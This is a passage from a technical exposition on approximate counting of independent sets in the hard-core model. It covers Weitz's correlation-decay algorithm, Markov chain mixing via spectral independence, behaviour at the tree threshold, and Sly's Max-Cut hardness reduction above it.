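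We can go from the first weight to the second by emptying the copies one at a time, which writes the ratio as a telescoping product. The $i$-th factor is the ratio for $v_i$ when $v_1,\dots,v_{i-1}$ are empty and $v_{i+1},\dots,v_k$ are occupied. Since $v_i$ has only one neighbour, that factor is $\lambda^{1/k}/(1+R_{u_i})$, where $R_{u_i}$ is the ratio for $u_i$ after deleting $v_i$ and fixing the other copies as described. Multiplying the factors gives

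$$R_v=\lambda\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1+R_{u_i}}.$$

This has the same form as the recursion for a tree, but each $R_{u_i}$ now refers to a slightly different graph. Applying the same step to $u_i$, then to its neighbours and so on, leaves one fewer unfixed vertex each time, so the process ends.

The full process is a calculation on the tree of self-avoiding walks from $v$, which are the walks that never visit a vertex twice. Each walk is a vertex of the tree, and its children extend it by one step. When a walk returns to a vertex $u$ it has already visited, that branch ends in a leaf, a copy of $u$ whose state is fixed. To decide the state, we number the edges at every vertex in advance. The leaf is occupied if the walk returned to $u$ by a higher-numbered edge than the one it left by, and empty otherwise. Reversing the rule everywhere works equally well, since it corresponds to emptying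 the copies in the opposite order.

The four-cycle has few enough walks to follow by hand. Start at vertex 1, and number its edge to vertex 2 before its edge to vertex 4. There are two branches:

- The walk 1, 2, 3, 4 returns to 1 along the higher-numbered edge, so the final copy of 1 is occupied. Going back up, vertex 4 has ratio 0, vertex 3 has ratio $\lambda$, and vertex 2 has ratio $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.
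- The walk 1, 4, 3, 2 returns to 1 along the lower-numbered edge, so the final copy of 1 is empty. Vertex 2 has ratio $\lambda$, vertex 3 has ratio $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and vertex 4 has ratio $\lambda(1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$.

Combining them at the root gives

$$R_1=\lambda\cdot\frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}\cdot\frac{1+2\lambda}{1+3\lambda+\lambda^2}=\frac{\lambda(1+\lambda)}{1+3\lambda+\lambda^2}.$$

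A direct count confirms this. If vertex 1 is occupied, only vertex 3 is free, so the total weight is $\lambda(1+\lambda)$. If vertex 1 is empty, the other three vertices form a path with total weight $1+3\lambda+\lambda^2$. At $\lambda=1$ the ratio is $2/5$, so vertex 1 is empty with probability $5/7$. This probability is the first factor in the telescoping product for $1/Z$.

The fixed leaves make the answer exact. Without them the recursion would go round the cycle forever, as loopy belief propagation does. The construction works for any model with two states per vertex, including the Ising model, not just for independent sets. It does not make exact computation easier, because a graph can have exponentially many self-avoiding walks.

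### Why the regular tree is the worst case

The algorithm saves time by ignoring the distant parts of the self-avoiding-walk tree. To justify this, Weitz needs a guarantee that those parts have little influence on the root even when some vertices near the root have fixed states, as the cycle-closing leaves do.

The guarantee is called strong spatial mixing. Take two ways, $\sigma$ and $\tau$, of fixing the states of some vertices, and let $S$ be the set of vertices on which they differ. A graph has strong spatial mixing with rate $\delta$ if, for every vertex $v$ and every such pair,

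$$\left|\Pr[v\text{ occupied}\mid\sigma]-\Pr[v\text{ occupied}\mid\tau]\right|\le\delta(\mathrm{dist}(v,S)),$$

where $\delta(\ell)$ falls to zero as $\ell$ grows. Weak spatial mixing uses the distance to the nearest fixed vertex instead of the distance to $S$, so it provides no guarantee when there are fixed vertices next to $v$, even if $\sigma$ and $\tau$ agree on them. One might expect such extra fixed vertices only to shield $v$ from distant changes. Weitz points out that this fails for the ferromagnetic Ising model with a field on some graphs, where fixing nearby spins can move $v$ into a range in which it is more sensitive.

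For the hard-core model, Weitz proves that the infinite $\Delta$-regular tree is the worst case among all graphs of maximum degree $\Delta$. The self-avoiding-walk tree has no more branches at any vertex than the regular tree. Removing a branch has the same effect on the root as fixing its top vertex to be empty, and fixing a vertex to be occupied has the same effect as fixing its neighbours to be empty. So every self-avoiding-walk tree can be treated as a regular tree in which some vertices are empty (fugacity 0).

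It remains to show that lowering the fugacity at some vertices cannot make the root more sensitive to the boundary. Let $R^{E}$ and $R^{O}$ be the largest and smallest ratios at the root that a boundary $\ell$ levels down can produce. Weitz proves by induction on $\ell$ that $R^{E}/R^{O}$ is greatest when every vertex has the full fugacity $\lambda$. One half of the induction is immediate, because the recursion gives

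$$\frac{R^{E}_{\ell+1}}{R^{O}_{\ell+1}}=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1+R^{E}_{\ell,i}}{1+R^{O}_{\ell,i}},$$

where the second subscript labels the children. To continue, Weitz also has to show that $(1+R^{E})/(1+R^{O})$ is greatest in the uniform tree, which takes most of the work. The result is less obvious than it looks. If the fugacities already differ from vertex to vertex, lowering some of them can increase the root's sensitivity.

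On the regular tree, the rate for strong spatial mixing is at most $(1+\lambda)(\lambda+(1+\lambda)^{\Delta})/\lambda$ times the rate for weak spatial mixing. This factor is 66 for $\Delta=5$ and $\lambda=1$. Every graph of maximum degree $\Delta$ therefore has strong spatial mixing at every $\lambda\le\lambda_c$, as Alan Sokal had conjectured, and below $\lambda_c$ the influence falls exponentially with distance.

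Some graphs have a much higher critical fugacity than the regular tree of the same degree. The square lattice has $\Delta=4$, so the theorem covers it up to $\lambda=27/16\approx1.69$, but its critical fugacity is about 3.79 according to simulations. For models with more than two states per vertex, the regular tree need not be the worst case, as Weitz noted in a 2007 talk, citing a result of Sly.

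### Cutting the tree at logarithmic depth

Weitz's algorithm runs the recursion to a depth $\ell$ and stops. Every ratio at that depth lies between 0 and $\lambda$ (unless the vertex is fixed), so the algorithm uses these two extremes to compute lower and upper bounds at the root. On the square with $\lambda=1$, stopping at depth 2 gives a probability between 0.200 and 0.308 that vertex 1 is occupied. Stopping at depth 3 narrows this to between 0.265 and 0.308. The exact value is $2/7\approx0.286$.

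If the influence of level $\ell$ on the root falls like $e^{-\alpha\ell}$, the gap between the bounds falls at the same rate. Since each marginal has to be accurate to within about $\varepsilon/(2n)$, the depth has to be about $\ln(n/\varepsilon)/\alpha$. A tree of depth $\ell$ has about $(\Delta-1)^{\ell}$ vertices. Ignoring constants, the total time for all $n$ marginals is

$$n\cdot(\Delta-1)^{\ln(n/\varepsilon)/\alpha}\le\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1+\ln(\Delta-1)/\alpha}.$$

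For fixed $\Delta$ and fixed $\lambda<\lambda_c$, the running time is polynomial, so the algorithm is an FPTAS. It also returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds on $Z$, which sampling methods cannot do.

The exponent can be enormous. From the slope at the fixed point, $\alpha=-\ln|f'(\hat R)|$. With $\lambda=1$, which corresponds to fair input bits in the edge-unit network, the bound works out as follows:

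| $\Delta$ | $\lvert f'(\hat R)\rvert$ | Exponent of $n/\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.635 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.827 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 71 |

With 1,000 vertices and an error of 10%, the algorithm needs a depth of about 22 and about four million tree vertices for each marginal when $\Delta=3$. When $\Delta=5$, the required depth is about 500 because $\lambda=1$ is only 5% below the threshold of 1.053, and the computation is infeasible. Near $\lambda_c$, the exponent of the running time grows in inverse proportion to the relative distance from the threshold. It also grows with $\ln(\Delta-1)$ even when that distance is fixed, so the running time is no longer polynomial if the maximum degree increases with the size of the graph.

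Weitz's algorithm nevertheless improved substantially on the best earlier algorithms for general graphs, which reached only $\lambda=2/(\Delta-2)$, or 0.67 for $\Delta=5$. To Weitz's knowledge, it was also the first deterministic approximation scheme for a natural #P-complete problem.

### Polynomial interpolation

A different deterministic method reaches the same threshold by treating $Z$ as a polynomial in a complex variable. Alexander Barvinok developed the general approach. At $\lambda=0$ only the empty set counts, so $\ln Z=0$, and one can try to reach the desired $\lambda$ by expanding $\ln Z$ in powers of $\lambda$. For the four-cycle,

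$$\ln(1+4\lambda+2\lambda^2)=4\lambda-6\lambda^2+\tfrac{40}{3}\lambda^3-\cdots$$

The logarithm is undefined where $Z=0$, so this series converges only when $\lambda$ is closer to the origin than the nearest zero is. For the square, the zeros of $Z$ are at $-0.293$ and $-1.707$, so the series diverges at $\lambda=1$ even though $Z$ has no zeros between 0 and 1. Barvinok avoids this by changing variables with a polynomial that maps a disc slightly larger than the unit disc into a thin strip around the segment from 0 to $\lambda$. If $Z$ has no zeros in the strip, the series in the new variable converges, its truncation error shrinks geometrically, and about $\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ terms are enough.

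Computing those terms by brute force takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$, slightly more than polynomial. Viresh Patel and Guus Regts reduced this to polynomial time for graphs of bounded degree. The $m$-th coefficient depends only on the connected pieces of the graph with at most $m$ vertices. There are at most $nC^m$ of these for some constant $C$, which is polynomial in $n$ when $m$ is logarithmic. Han Peters and Regts then proved another conjecture of Sokal's, that for every $\lambda<\lambda_c$ there is a zero-free strip that works for all graphs of maximum degree $\Delta$. As with Weitz's algorithm, the exponent in the running time depends on $\Delta$ and on the distance from $\lambda_c$.

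### Markov chains and spectral independence

In practice, sampling is much faster. The standard method is Glauber dynamics, which updates one vertex, chosen uniformly at random, at each step. If any neighbour is occupied, the vertex stays empty. Otherwise it becomes occupied with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and empty with probability $1/(1+\lambda)$. Over time the distribution of the current independent set approaches the Gibbs distribution. The mixing time is the number of steps needed, from the worst starting point, to bring the total variation distance between these two distributions below $1/4$.

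The difficulty is proving that the mixing time is short. Weitz's theorem implied a bound of $O(n^2)$ steps for all $\lambda<\lambda_c$, but only for graphs such as lattices, in which the number of vertices within distance $r$ of a given vertex grows more slowly than exponentially. The extension to all graphs came from an idea of Anari, Liu and Oveis Gharan (2020), called spectral independence. They define the influence of vertex $i$ on vertex $j$ as

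$$\Psi(i,j)=\Pr[j\text{ occupied}\mid i\text{ occupied}]-\Pr[j\text{ occupied}\mid i\text{ empty}].$$

The Gibbs distribution is spectrally independent with constant $C$ if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $\Psi$ is at most $C$, both before and after fixing the states of any set of vertices. If the vertices were independent, $\Psi$ would be the identity matrix and $C$ would be 1.

For the square at $\lambda=1$, a vertex has influence $-0.4$ on each neighbour and $0.3$ on the opposite vertex. The largest eigenvalue is $1+0.4+0.4+0.3=2.1$, with eigenvector $(1,-1,1,-1)$. So the variance of the imbalance, the number of occupied odd vertices minus the number of occupied even ones, is 2.1 times what it would be for independent vertices with the same marginals. The same odd-against-even pattern becomes unstable on the tree at $\lambda_c$.

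The eigenvalue bound implies that, for any function of the configuration, learning the state of one randomly chosen vertex removes at most a fraction $C/n$ of the function's variance on average. The same bound holds after fixing other vertices, so a sizeable part of the variance remains even after most of the vertices have been revealed one at a time. If the degree is bounded and a small constant fraction of the vertices remains hidden, these vertices mostly form small, separate clusters, on which Glauber dynamics is easy to analyse.

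On a tree, the counting of disagreements shows how large $C$ has to be. Write $\kappa=|f'(\hat R)|$. Changing the state of the root causes $\Delta p=\frac{\Delta}{\Delta-1}\kappa$ disagreements on average among its children, and each further level multiplies the number by $\kappa$. Adding up all the levels, including the root itself, gives

$$C=1+\frac{\Delta}{\Delta-1}\cdot\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}.$$

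Chen, Ju and colleagues proved that this bound holds for every graph of maximum degree $\Delta$ and that the constant cannot be improved. At $\lambda=1$ it is 3.6 for $\Delta=3$ and about 64 for $\Delta=5$.

The resulting running times are close to the best possible. *Spectral Independence and Local-to-Global Techniques for Optimal Mixing of Markov Chains* (2023) describes how the mixing time is at most a constant times $n\log n$ for any fixed relative distance below $\lambda_c$. The constant at first depended on both $\Delta$ and the distance, but Chen, Feng, Yin and Zhang, and independently Chen and Eldan, removed the dependence on $\Delta$. For $\Delta=5$ and $\lambda=1$, Glauber dynamics therefore takes order $n\log n$ steps, compared with order $n^{71}$ for Weitz's bound, although the constant may be large.

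Samples become an estimate of $Z$ by annealing, which means raising the fugacity from near 0 to $\lambda$ in small steps. If $X$ is a random independent set at fugacity $\lambda_i$, then

$$\frac{Z(\lambda_{i+1})}{Z(\lambda_i)}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_{i+1}}{\lambda_i}\right)^{|X|}\right],$$

and the product of these ratios gives $Z$. Unlike the product over vertices, annealing can use far fewer than $n$ factors. Ju and colleagues show that, up to and slightly above $\lambda_c$, it can estimate $Z$ to a fixed accuracy with almost the same bound on running time as for drawing a single sample.

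### At the threshold itself

All the algorithms described so far need $\lambda$ to be strictly below $\lambda_c$, and the hardness theorems apply strictly above it. At $\lambda_c$, the influence of a distant boundary still vanishes, but very slowly. For $\Delta=3$ and $\lambda=4$ the fixed point is $\hat R=1$, and expanding the recursion around it shows that two levels turn a small deviation $s$ in $\ln R$ into about $s-s^3/8$. After $\ell$ levels the deviation is roughly $2.8/\sqrt{\ell}$, which is still 0.28 after 100 levels and reaches 0.01 only after about 80,000. To reach the accuracy of order $\varepsilon/n$ that counting requires, the recursion would need a depth of order $n^2$. No self-avoiding walk is longer than $n$, so Weitz's algorithm would have to examine the whole tree.

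Glauber dynamics does much better. Xiaoyu Chen, Zongchen Chen, Yitong Yin and Xinyuan Zhang proved in 2025 that its mixing time at exactly $\lambda_c$ is polynomial on every graph of maximum degree $\Delta$. Randomised algorithms can therefore approximate the partition function efficiently at the critical point, while the hardness results apply above it. According to Chen and Jiang, the 2025 upper bound on the mixing time was about $n^{12.88}$ for large $\Delta$. Chen, Chen, Yin and Zhang also constructed graphs that need at least on the order of $n^{4/3}$ steps, so the nearly linear mixing found below the threshold does not extend to $\lambda_c$. They proved polynomial mixing for the critical Ising model without a field as well.

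Why is the mixing time polynomial when the correlations spread without limit? Part of the answer is in an inequality that Ju and colleagues use, which bounds the mixing time, up to logarithmic factors, by

$$n\cdot\exp\left(\int_0^{\lambda}\frac{C(a)-1}{a}\,da\right),$$

where $C(a)$ is essentially the spectral independence constant at fugacity $a$. At a relative distance $y$ below $\lambda_c$, this constant is at most about $\frac{2(\Delta-1)}{(\Delta-2)\,y}$. The integral of $1/y$ grows only like $\ln(1/y)$, and the exponential turns a logarithm into a power. On a finite graph, $C$ also stops growing at some point. Ju and colleagues prove that for fixed $\Delta$ it never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt n$ at the threshold, so the growth stops at $y\approx1/\sqrt n$. The integral is then about $\left(1+\frac{1}{\Delta-2}\right)\ln n$, which gives a mixing time of about

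$$n^{2+1/(\Delta-2)}.$$

If $C$ had grown like $1/y^2$ down to the same distance, the bound would have been exponential in $\sqrt n$.

Chen and Jiang first announced a mixing-time bound of about $n^{7.44}$ for large $\Delta$, relying on a proof that $C$ is of order $\sqrt n$. The proof's comparison of the graph with a tree was flawed, and they withdrew it. Their corrected paper has a bound of about $n^{4+4/(\Delta-2)}$. Ju and colleagues then proved the $\sqrt n$ bound by working on the original graph and measuring how far the marginals can move when the fugacities at individual vertices change by a small but finite amount. They also raised the lower bound on the worst-case mixing time to order $n^{3/2}$. The true exponent is therefore between 1.5 and 3 for $\Delta=3$, and between 1.5 and slightly more than 2 for large $\Delta$.

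Chen, Ju and colleagues extended polynomial mixing to general critical antiferromagnetic models with two states per vertex, with an exponent of about 6.83 for large $\Delta$. When $b>1$, their theorem requires every vertex to have exactly $\Delta$ neighbours. For the critical Ising model on regular graphs, Ferenc Bencs and colleagues obtained a mixing time of about $n^{2+2/(\Delta-2)}$ in 2026.

The change from polynomial to exponential time just above $\lambda_c$ is gradual on finite graphs. Let $\lambda=(1+\delta)\lambda_c$, with $\delta$ small. For each fixed $\Delta$, Ju and colleagues show that the worst-case mixing time is a power of $n$ multiplied by an exponential factor of the form

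$$\exp\left(\Theta\left(\frac{n\delta^2}{\Delta}\right)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". The mixing time stays polynomial as long as $\delta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\Delta\ln n/n}$. For a graph with a million vertices and $\Delta=3$, this expression is about 0.6%, so the range of fugacities in which sampling remains feasible extends slightly past the threshold and narrows as graphs grow. At any fixed $\delta>0$, the mixing time is exponential in the worst case.

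At the critical point, the known deterministic algorithms are still slower than the randomized ones. The best, also due to Chen, Chen, Yin and Zhang, takes time $\exp(O(\sqrt n\log^2(n/\varepsilon)))$ for fixed $\Delta$. This is much faster than listing all the independent sets but far from polynomial. It is not known whether a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm exists at $\lambda_c$.

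## Why estimation becomes NP-hard above the threshold

Above $\lambda_c$, the infinite tree has two stable arrangements, one with crowded even levels and one with crowded odd levels. Sly's 2010 hardness proof uses a finite graph that also has two arrangements, so it can store one bit. Sly joins many copies of this graph into a larger one, whose partition function gives the answer to Max-Cut, an NP-hard problem.

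A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two groups, and its size is the number of edges with one end in each group. Max-Cut is the problem of finding the largest cut. The largest cut of a four-cycle has size 4, because grouping opposite corners cuts every edge. The largest cut of a triangle has size 2, because two of the three vertices must share a group.

### Two phases on a random bipartite graph

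A graph is bipartite if its vertices split into two sides and every edge joins one side to the other. We can build a random one by taking $n$ vertices on each side and pairing up the two sides at random $\Delta$ times, adding an edge for every pair. The resulting graph has few short cycles, so the surroundings of most vertices look like the $\Delta$-regular tree.

Mossel, Weitz and Wormald, in *On the hardness of sampling independent sets beyond the tree threshold*, studied how independent sets divide between the two sides. Let $Z_{x,y}$ be the total weight of the independent sets that contain $xn$ vertices on the left and $yn$ on the right. Its average over the random graphs is

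$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{x,y}]=\lambda^{(x+y)n}\binom{n}{xn}\binom{n}{yn}\left[\binom{(1-y)n}{xn}\bigg/\binom{n}{xn}\right]^{\Delta}.$$

The factor before the bracket is the weight of one such set times the number of ways to choose its vertices. The bracket is the probability that one random pairing matches no chosen left vertex with a chosen right vertex.

For large $n$ this average grows like $e^{n\Phi(x,y)}$ for some function $\Phi$, so the densities at which $\Phi$ is largest account for nearly all the average weight. Up to $\lambda_c$, $\Phi$ has a single peak, at $x=y$. Above $\lambda_c$, it has two equal peaks, one where the left side is crowded and one where the right side is. The densities at these peaks equal those of the crowded and sparse levels of the infinite tree.

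For $\Delta=3$ and $\lambda=5$, 65% of one side and 10% of the other are occupied at the peaks of $\Phi$. Among balanced choices, $\Phi$ is largest when 35% of each side is occupied, but it is still about 0.0071 lower than at the peaks. With $n=10{,}000$, balanced sets therefore have roughly $10^{31}$ times less weight than sets crowded on one side.

This gap makes Glauber dynamics mix slowly. The chain changes one vertex at a time, so to get from a set with more vertices on the left to one with more on the right, it must pass through a balanced set, which has equal numbers on both sides. If balanced sets have total probability $b$ and the two phases each have about half the rest, the mixing time is at least about $1/(16b)$, which is exponential in $n$. A chain that changes many vertices per step has the same problem if that number is a small enough fraction of $n$.

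The average over graphs could be misleading, because a few unusual graphs might contribute most of it. To rule this out, Mossel and colleagues also computed the average of $Z_{x,y}^2$, which is a sum over pairs of independent sets. If most of this sum comes from pairs that overlap only as much as two unrelated sets would, a typical graph has a value of $Z_{x,y}$ close to the average. They could verify this condition for densities near $1/\Delta$, the density of both sides at $\lambda_c$, so their theorem covers almost all random bipartite graphs, but only for fugacities just above the threshold.

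Slow mixing does not prove that estimating $Z$ is hard. Local Markov chains can also take exponential time on the ferromagnetic Ising model, yet Jerrum and Sinclair found an FPRAS for it. *Computational Thresholds for Balanced and Fixed-Slice Independent Sets in Bipartite Graphs* (Narang, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that known algorithms can sample from the hard-core model even on random bipartite graphs at every fugacity if $\Delta$ is a large enough constant. Mossel and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that estimating $Z$ is NP-hard on general graphs for every $\lambda>\lambda_c$, and suggested using the two phases to encode a binary variable.

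### A graph that stores one bit

To connect these graphs to one another, one needs vertices with room for another edge. But every vertex of a $\Delta$-regular graph already has $\Delta$ neighbours. Sly gets around this with a modified random graph, called a gadget:

1. Make a plus side and a minus side, each with $n$ ordinary vertices and a much smaller number of special ones, about $n^{\theta+\psi}$. Here $\theta$ and $\psi$ are small positive constants, both below $1/8$.
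2. Pair up the two sides at random $\Delta-1$ times. Then pair up the ordinary vertices once more, leaving out the special ones. Ordinary vertices now have $\Delta$ neighbours and special ones have $\Delta-1$.
3. Attach trees to each side, using the special vertices as their leaves. Every tree vertex above the leaves has $\Delta-1$ children. The root has no parent, so it has room for one more neighbour.

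The roots, about $n^\theta$ on each side, serve as connectors. The phase of an independent set is plus if the set contains at least as many ordinary vertices from the plus side as from the minus side, and minus otherwise.

Sly proves that in almost every such gadget, each phase has probability at least $1/n$ and, given the phase, the connectors are almost independent. A connector is then occupied with probability $\rho_+$ on the crowded side and $\rho_-$ on the sparse side. The occupation probability of the tree's root alternates between these same two values, which are about 0.72 and 0.28 for $\Delta=3$ and $\lambda=5$. Given the phase, the probability of every joint state of the connectors is within a relative error of $n^{-2\theta}$ of its value under exact independence.

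The trees make this accuracy possible. On the random graph alone, the argument determines the weight of a joint state of the special vertices only to within a factor of about $\sqrt n$, which is too coarse. But each connector is the root of its own tree, so the connectors are exactly independent once the states of the special vertices are fixed. Given the phase, almost every pattern on a tree's leaves has a negligible further effect on its root. The exceptional patterns are so improbable that an error of a factor of $\sqrt n$ in their weight makes no difference.

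### Wiring the gadgets together

Suppose we want to find the largest cut of an arbitrary graph $H$. We replace each vertex of $H$ with a copy of the gadget. For each edge of $H$, we add $k=n^{3\theta/4}$ edges between the plus connectors of the two corresponding gadgets and another $k$ between their minus connectors. If $H$ has at most $n^{\theta/4}/(\Delta-1)$ vertices, there are enough connectors to use each at most once, so the maximum degree remains $\Delta$.

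An added edge rules out every independent set that contains both its ends. Consider two gadgets joined by one plus edge and one minus edge. If the gadgets are in the same phase, one of these edges joins two crowded sides and the other joins two sparse sides. The probability that neither edge has both ends occupied is

$$(1-\rho_+^2)(1-\rho_-^2).$$

If the gadgets are in opposite phases, each edge joins a crowded side to a sparse one, and the probability is $(1-\rho_+\rho_-)^2$. Opposite phases always do better, because

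$$(1-\rho_+\rho_-)^2-(1-\rho_+^2)(1-\rho_-^2)=(\rho_+-\rho_-)^2>0.$$

For $\Delta=3$, the difference between the two probabilities is $1-4/\lambda$, which is zero at the threshold $\lambda_c=4$. At $\lambda=5$ the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.44, so each pair of added edges favours opposite phases by a factor of $g=16/11\approx1.45$. For $\Delta=6$ and $\lambda=1$, Sly gives $\rho_+\approx0.423$ and $\rho_-\approx0.056$, so $g\approx1.16$.

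Choosing a phase for every gadget divides the vertices of $H$ into two groups, and so defines a cut. With $k$ pairs of added edges for each edge of $H$, the total weight of the independent sets with a given pattern of phases is approximately

$$Z(\text{pattern})\approx C\cdot Z_0(\text{pattern})\cdot g^{\,k\cdot\text{cut(pattern)}},$$

where $Z_0$ is the weight of the pattern before the gadgets were joined and $C$ is the same for every pattern. The phases behave like the spins of an antiferromagnetic Ising model on $H$, and increasing $k$ makes the interaction as strong as we like.

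Suppose $H$ is a triangle, the two phases are equally likely in a separate gadget, and $g=16/11$. Two of the eight patterns give all three gadgets the same phase, and the other six cut two edges. With $k=10$, the chance that all three gadgets have the same phase is about 1 in 5,400.

For a general $H$, a maximum cut has an advantage of at least a factor of $g^k$ over any smaller cut. If there are $m$ gadgets, unequal phase probabilities change the weight of a pattern by at most a factor of $n^m$, and at most $2^m$ patterns are not maximum cuts. Since $m \le n^{\theta/4}$ and $k = n^{3\theta/4}$, the advantage outweighs both effects when $n$ is large, so almost all the weight of the joined graph belongs to independent sets whose phases form a maximum cut of $H$.

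An FPRAS for the partition function would also give a fast way to sample independent sets. We could draw one from the joined graph, read off the phase of each gadget, and obtain a maximum cut of $H$ with high probability. So nearly every input that makes the joined graph's edge-unit network fire encodes a maximum cut.

The size of the joined graph is polynomial in the size of $H$, as the proof requires, but the polynomial is enormous. Because $\theta$ is below $1/8$, a ten-vertex $H$ with $\Delta=3$ needs gadgets with more than $10^{41}$ vertices.

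### Why the assumption is NP ≠ RP

The procedure can fail because both the gadget construction and the hypothetical FPRAS are randomized. To decide whether $H$ has a cut of at least $s$ edges, we count the edges in the cut the procedure returns and answer "yes" only if there are at least $s$. This test may miss a cut that exists, but it never wrongly answers "yes". RP allows this one-sided error, so an FPRAS would put an NP-hard problem, and therefore every problem in NP, in RP.

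Sly and Sun (2012), in *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs*, later used gadgets of a fixed size, which a computer can find by exhaustive search. The reduction itself therefore needs no randomness, so a deterministic polynomial-time approximation scheme above the threshold would give P = NP.

### From just above the threshold to every higher fugacity

Sly's main theorem covers only fugacities between $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_c+\varepsilon(\Delta)$, where $\varepsilon(\Delta)>0$ depends on the degree. The upper limit exists because the proof relies on a calculation with pairs of independent sets that was available only near the threshold.

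The value $\lambda=1$ is 31% above the threshold for $\Delta=6$, so this case needed a separate computer check. The result extends to larger $\Delta$ because a graph of maximum degree 6 also satisfies any larger degree bound.

The same inclusion explains the gaps that Galanis and colleagues left for degrees 4 and 5 in 2011. Their result for $\Delta=3$ covers every $\lambda>4$ and carries over to larger degrees. For $\Delta=4$ they also covered the range from the threshold up to about 2.015, but not the values from there to 4.

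Two independent papers closed the gaps in 2012. One of them, *Inapproximability of the Partition Function for the Antiferromagnetic Ising and Hard-Core Models* (Galanis, Štefankovič and Vigoda, 2012), keeps Sly's gadget but analyses pairs of configurations more simply, by relating them to the recursion on the tree. It settles the hard-core model for degrees 3, 4 and 5, and proves hardness for the antiferromagnetic Ising model without a field at every $|\beta|$ above its tree threshold.

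Sly and Sun avoided analysing pairs of configurations, and their proof covers the hard-core model at every $\lambda>\lambda_c$ and the antiferromagnetic Ising model with any field. They computed the limit of $\log Z/n$ on large bipartite graphs that look like trees around most vertices. This determines $Z$ only to within a factor $e^{\epsilon n}$ for any small $\epsilon>0$, which is not accurate enough for Sly's original gadget. But with gadgets of a fixed size, they only need to approximate Max-Cut. Alimonti and Kann had already shown that approximating Max-Cut to arbitrary accuracy is NP-hard, even on graphs in which every vertex has three neighbours.

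Let $H$ be such a graph with $m$ vertices, and let $Z_0$ now be the partition function of the separate gadgets. Sly and Sun add $2k$ pairs of edges for each edge of $H$. Up to a small correction, they show that

$$2^{-m}\le\frac{Z}{Z_0\,\Gamma^{2k|E|}\,g^{2k\,\text{MaxCut}(H)}}\le1,$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in $H$ and $\Gamma=(1-\rho_+^2)(1-\rho_-^2)$ in the hard-core model. The gadgets have constant size, so $Z_0$ is easy to compute. Taking logarithms then determines the maximum cut to within

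$$\frac{m\ln2}{2k\ln g}$$

edges. At $\Delta=3$ and $\lambda=5$ this is about $0.92m/k$. A random division cuts half of the $3m/2$ edges on average, so the maximum cut has at least $3m/4$ edges. With $k=100$ the relative error is at most about 1.2%, and a larger $k$ makes it as small as needed.

This argument works even when the estimate of $Z$ is very bad. If the joined graph has $N$ vertices and the estimate of $Z$ is off by a factor of $e^{cN}$, the error in $\log Z$ is $cN$. Since $N$ is a constant times $m$, a small enough $c$ adds only a small fraction of $m$ to the error in the cut. For every $\Delta\ge3$ and $\lambda>\lambda_c$, approximating the partition function of $\Delta$-regular graphs to within a factor of $e^{cn}$ is therefore NP-hard for some $c>0$. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time method can get even the error in $\log Z$ per vertex below $c$ on every such graph.

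Together with Weitz's algorithm, its extension to the antiferromagnetic Ising model, and Jerrum and Sinclair's FPRAS for the ferromagnetic Ising model, these theorems classify almost every case of the hard-core and Ising models on bounded-degree graphs as easy or hard to approximate.

### Other models

*Critical window for approximate counting in dense Ising models* (2026) describes this kind of reduction as the main template for proving that partition functions are hard to approximate, and applies it to Ising models in which every pair of spins can interact. Its gadgets are complete graphs, in which all vertices are neighbours. Above a critical interaction strength, the spins in each gadget mostly agree, so the gadget is in either a plus or a minus phase. Negative interactions between gadgets favour opposite phases.

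*Inapproximability for Antiferromagnetic Spin Systems in the Tree Non-Uniqueness Region* (Galanis, Štefankovič and Vigoda, 2013) extended the method to models with more than two states per vertex, such as colourings, which assign one of $k$ colours to each vertex so that neighbours always differ. For even $k\ge4$ with $k<\Delta$, the paper proved that counting colourings has no FPRAS unless NP = RP, even on triangle-free $\Delta$-regular graphs. However, a constant times $\Delta/\log\Delta$ colours are always enough to colour a triangle-free graph, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds such a colouring. For large $\Delta$ there is thus a wide range of even $k$ in which it is easy to find one colouring but NP-hard to estimate the number of colourings.

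### How close to the threshold hardness begins

For any fixed $\lambda$ above $\lambda_c$, a gadget of fixed size is enough. As $\lambda$ approaches $\lambda_c$, the two phases become more alike and each connection has less effect. For $\Delta=3$ and $\lambda=4.04$, one pair of edges favours opposite phases by a factor of only 1.018, so getting the same effect takes about 21 times as many connections as at $\lambda=5$. The gadget must also grow to keep its phases distinct.

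Ju and colleagues built gadgets that work when $\lambda=(1+\delta)\lambda_c$, with $\delta$ shrinking as the graph grows. For any fixed $\xi$ between 0 and $1/2$, they prove that no polynomial-time randomised algorithm can approximate $Z$ at $\delta\approx n^{-1/2+\xi}$ unless NP = RP. Glauber dynamics mixes in polynomial time when $\delta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\Delta\log n/n}$, so under the same assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the exponent $-1/2$.

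They also relate the running time above this boundary to that of SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. Here $n\delta^2/\Delta$ corresponds to the length of the formula. A gadget needs about $\Delta/\delta^2$ vertices to have two distinct phases, so a graph with $n$ vertices has room for about $n\delta^2/\Delta$ gadgets, each representing one bit. If a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate $Z$ at $\delta\approx\log n/\sqrt n$, then a randomised algorithm could solve SAT on inputs of length $s$ in time about $e^{\sqrt s}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This would be far faster than any known algorithm, including the recent subexponential ones.

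### What the theorem does not claim

The hardness theorems are worst-case results over all graphs of maximum degree $\Delta$, so estimation could still be easy on most of these graphs above $\lambda_c$. For example, *Rapid Mixing on Random Regular Graphs beyond Uniqueness* (2025) proves that on random $\Delta$-regular graphs (not necessarily bipartite), Glauber dynamics mixes rapidly up to fugacities of order $1/\sqrt\Delta$, whereas $\lambda_c$ is about $e/\Delta$ for large $\Delta$.

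The theorems also leave open the complexity of approximate counting on bipartite graphs. In Sly's construction, the joined graph is bipartite only if $H$ is bipartite, and then Max-Cut is trivial because splitting $H$ into its two sides cuts every edge. Nobody has found an FPRAS for counting independent sets in bipartite graphs or proved that approximating the count is NP-hard.

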